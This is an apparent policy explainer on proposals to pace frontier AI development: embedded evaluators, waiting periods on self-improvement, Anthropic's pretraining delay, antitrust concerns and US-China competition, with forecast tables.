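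He proposed three steps. Each developer would give outside evaluators access like an employee's. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government support where the law made agreement difficult. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately.

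Rivals answered within a day. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier" (Gupta, 2026, *Elon Musk, Sam Altman back Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's call*). The Business Times (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* that he also pledged to adopt the evaluators. The other two replies included no specific commitment. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind approved of the direction but thought the details needed work.

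The speed of that commitment supports Amodei's theory of a "race to the top", in which a company that adopts good practices leads others to copy them. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that he uses recruitment to encourage this. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies then take more interest. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had also adopted frameworks similar to the RSP within months of its publication.

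Mowshowitz (2026) replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic has to stay near the front for this to work well, which speeds up the race it wants to make safer. If the practices that spread are still inadequate, they don't justify the faster race. Practices that demand little of a developer should also spread more easily than those that demand a lot. A rival can easily copy a published framework or admit a few evaluators, but it would lose sales by matching a long delay.

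### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator works inside a developer on behalf of an outside organisation and checks whether the company's safety practices match its promises. Embedded evaluators can also report incidents and examine training as it happens, which testers who receive only a finished model cannot do. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced such access for six METR staff. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

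Amodei compared evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that bank supervisors work because the government can punish a bank that ignores them. An evaluator without that backing can publish a critical report, but a company willing to endure the bad publicity can ignore it. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, adds that some people distrust evaluators because they have close ties to the industry and share funders with it.

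The arrangement would also strain METR, because six evaluators at each of four developers would take 24 of the 35 staff it had in August. But evaluators add almost no delay and use little compute, so they are a small part of the alignment tax. They make a developer's promise to slow down easier for rivals to believe, and compute auditors could do the same, but neither slows development by itself.

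### The November principles

Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, notes that Amodei's second essay appeared on 30 November, less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading. It proposes five principles for American law:

- Companies would assess the risks of each new frontier model and disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed organisations would test the models.
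- Every frontier developer would have to admit embedded evaluators.
- A speed limit would prevent "full" recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors without human intervention or understanding.
- The government would be able to pace the frontier, including by blocking training or deployment when safety had not kept up with capability.

The last principle resembles the rule that Anthropic gave up in February, but it would bind every company. That would remove the main objection to the old RSP, that one company might stop while the others continued, though it would still be hard to tell when a model has crossed a threshold. Writing for the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) prefers a limit on the compute that developers use for AI research, partly because disputed judgements about blocking a model seem unavoidable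 while the science of assessing risk is so weak.

Amodei's suggested speed limit is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days during which a developer could not use a much more capable model to improve future ones. Anthropic will try a 14-day version voluntarily. How much progress it loses depends on how much the new model would speed up research. If research went 1.8 times as fast with the new model, as METR found in its small trial, 14 days with the old model would produce as much as about eight days with the new one, so Anthropic would lose about six days of progress per wait.

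Lifland used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate how much such waits would delay two milestones. The figures are medians of very wide ranges. The figure for a wait of 60 to 90 days assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every improvement, however small.

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
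|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

Amodei also revealed that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he says the company wanted to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and was not responding to an incident. He calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart; six weeks is almost half of a three-month lead.

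This is the clearest example here of a training delay that was not forced by an accident. But Lifland's model suggests that it delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. The delay to Anthropic's next model may be longer, at six weeks, and could lose it customers, but the company's other research continues in the meantime. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the pause was real, since a company might finish pretraining one model and spend the next few weeks on post-training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a public false claim. Embedded evaluators could check the claim more reliably.

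### Objections to slowing down

Some critics accept the danger but do not trust the people proposing to manage it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei's company, Anthropic, was winning the race it wanted to slow. A general slowdown would tend to preserve its lead. Karpf also observes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares. Ingham (2026) reports in *Musk and Altman back Anthropic chief's call to slow AI race* that OpenAI did move its own sale into 2027. The conflict of interest is a reason to let someone else set the pace, but it does not refute the proposal, because a slowdown that benefits one company can also be good for everyone else.

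Investors are a second obstacle. Mills cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will spend more than $7 trillion scaling AI over five years. To profit from that investment, developers have to offer better models than their rivals and keep customers from switching to cheaper open ones. Shareholders might accept a six-week delay at one company, but they have more to lose from a rule that limits progress for years.

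President Trump has refused to slow AI down, writing "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" on his social network. Mills reports that Trump and others see a safe future for AI and point to legal liability as a reason for companies to make their products safe. Liability encourages care, but less so when the possible harm exceeds what a company can pay. If a company worth $1 trillion caused $10 trillion of damage, other people would bear at least $9 trillion of the loss. Amodei wants to keep liability and add regulation. The White House appears open to some precautions, since Amodei says its Accord on Super Intelligence advocates steps similar to embedded evaluators.

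**Delayed benefits.** Amodei takes the harm of delaying AI's benefits seriously. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to 10 years. As a rough calculation, suppose advanced AI would prevent a tenth of the about 60 million deaths each year. Delaying it by a year would then lead to 6 million deaths it could have prevented. To save as many lives on average, the delay would have to reduce the chance of a catastrophe that killed all 8 billion people by about 0.075 percentage points. The delay is therefore worth accepting if researchers can be expected to cut the risk by several percentage points in that year, but not if they would waste it.

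### The antitrust dispute

Competition law normally prevents rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. An agreement among three companies to delay new models for three months would protect the public if the models were dangerous, but if they were safe, it might only spare the companies the expense of competing. Amodei asked the US government for a narrow waiver that would let companies discuss safety, while Altman said safety work did not need to wait for one.

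On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the SpaceX business that includes xAI. They claim that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting an AI slowdown, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). If public statements alone could make companies liable, executives would have a reason to stop discussing a slowdown in public, where outsiders can see what they propose.

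In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the companies' request for an antitrust exemption a ruse and propose ways to structure safety talks without one. Most of the antitrust experts who answered in the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) also opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance could specify which safety information companies may share without letting them agree on prices or release dates. A government rule that sets the pace for everyone would avoid much of the antitrust problem, since the companies would be obeying the law instead of making a private agreement.

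### How much time safety needs

The deepest disagreement is about how much time safety work needs. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well. Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years, even if AI helps with the research. People who oppose any slowdown assume that safety work can succeed at the current pace. Akshay Krishnaswamy, chief architect at the software company Palantir, told Mills that "human willpower" could find a way to scale the models safely. None of them gives an estimate based on specific research tasks.

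Amodei and Lifland may differ partly because they have different standards for how low the risk must be. A year of work might cut a 20% risk to 5%, while cutting it to 0.1% might take a decade. But Amodei also says that good choices can make the risks "very small", so different standards probably do not explain the whole gap.

The amount of time matters because American developers cannot slow down indefinitely without losing their lead. In a paper on America's and China's prospects in 2028, Anthropic argued that democracies must lead in AI, and Amodei opposes a halt partly because an authoritarian state might then build powerful AI first. Suppose American developers are L months ahead of China's and slow down alone. China catches up by a month for each extra month they take to reach a dangerous level of capability, so they can take at most L extra months without falling behind.

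China would gain more slowly if some of its progress depended on American models. *America First*, an openly speculative essay, suggests that coordination within the United States might then be enough, and calls for someone to measure the dependence. If a fraction f of China's progress comes from following American models, China gains only 1 − f months for each extra month, and the limit becomes

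extra time = L ÷ (1 − f)

Amodei writes that American companies' models are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. The table uses a lead of nine months.

| Extra time that safety needs | Share of China's progress that must depend on American models |
|---|---|
| 9 months | none |
| 1 year | 25% |
| 2 years | 63% |
| 5 years | 85% |

Even Amodei's year or two is therefore longer than the lead he describes, unless China depends heavily on American models. He proposes restricting chip exports to lengthen the lead, and also holding talks with China. If making AI safe takes five years, a domestic slowdown could provide that time only under very favourable assumptions. This is why Lifland thinks an international agreement will probably be necessary. The AI Futures Project favours pausing AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious,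 and then trying hard to negotiate. If China insisted on racing, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without falling behind.

An agreement would also be difficult. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that restraint makes sense only if each side is confident that the other faces limits too, and proposes shared warning signs with enforceable brakes in place of trust. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, doubts that China would sign anything that left it permanently in second place, and wants the United States to be ready to threaten trade restrictions to get a mutual deal. This creates a conflict for American negotiators, because China would want them to give up the lead that lets their companies slow down safely.
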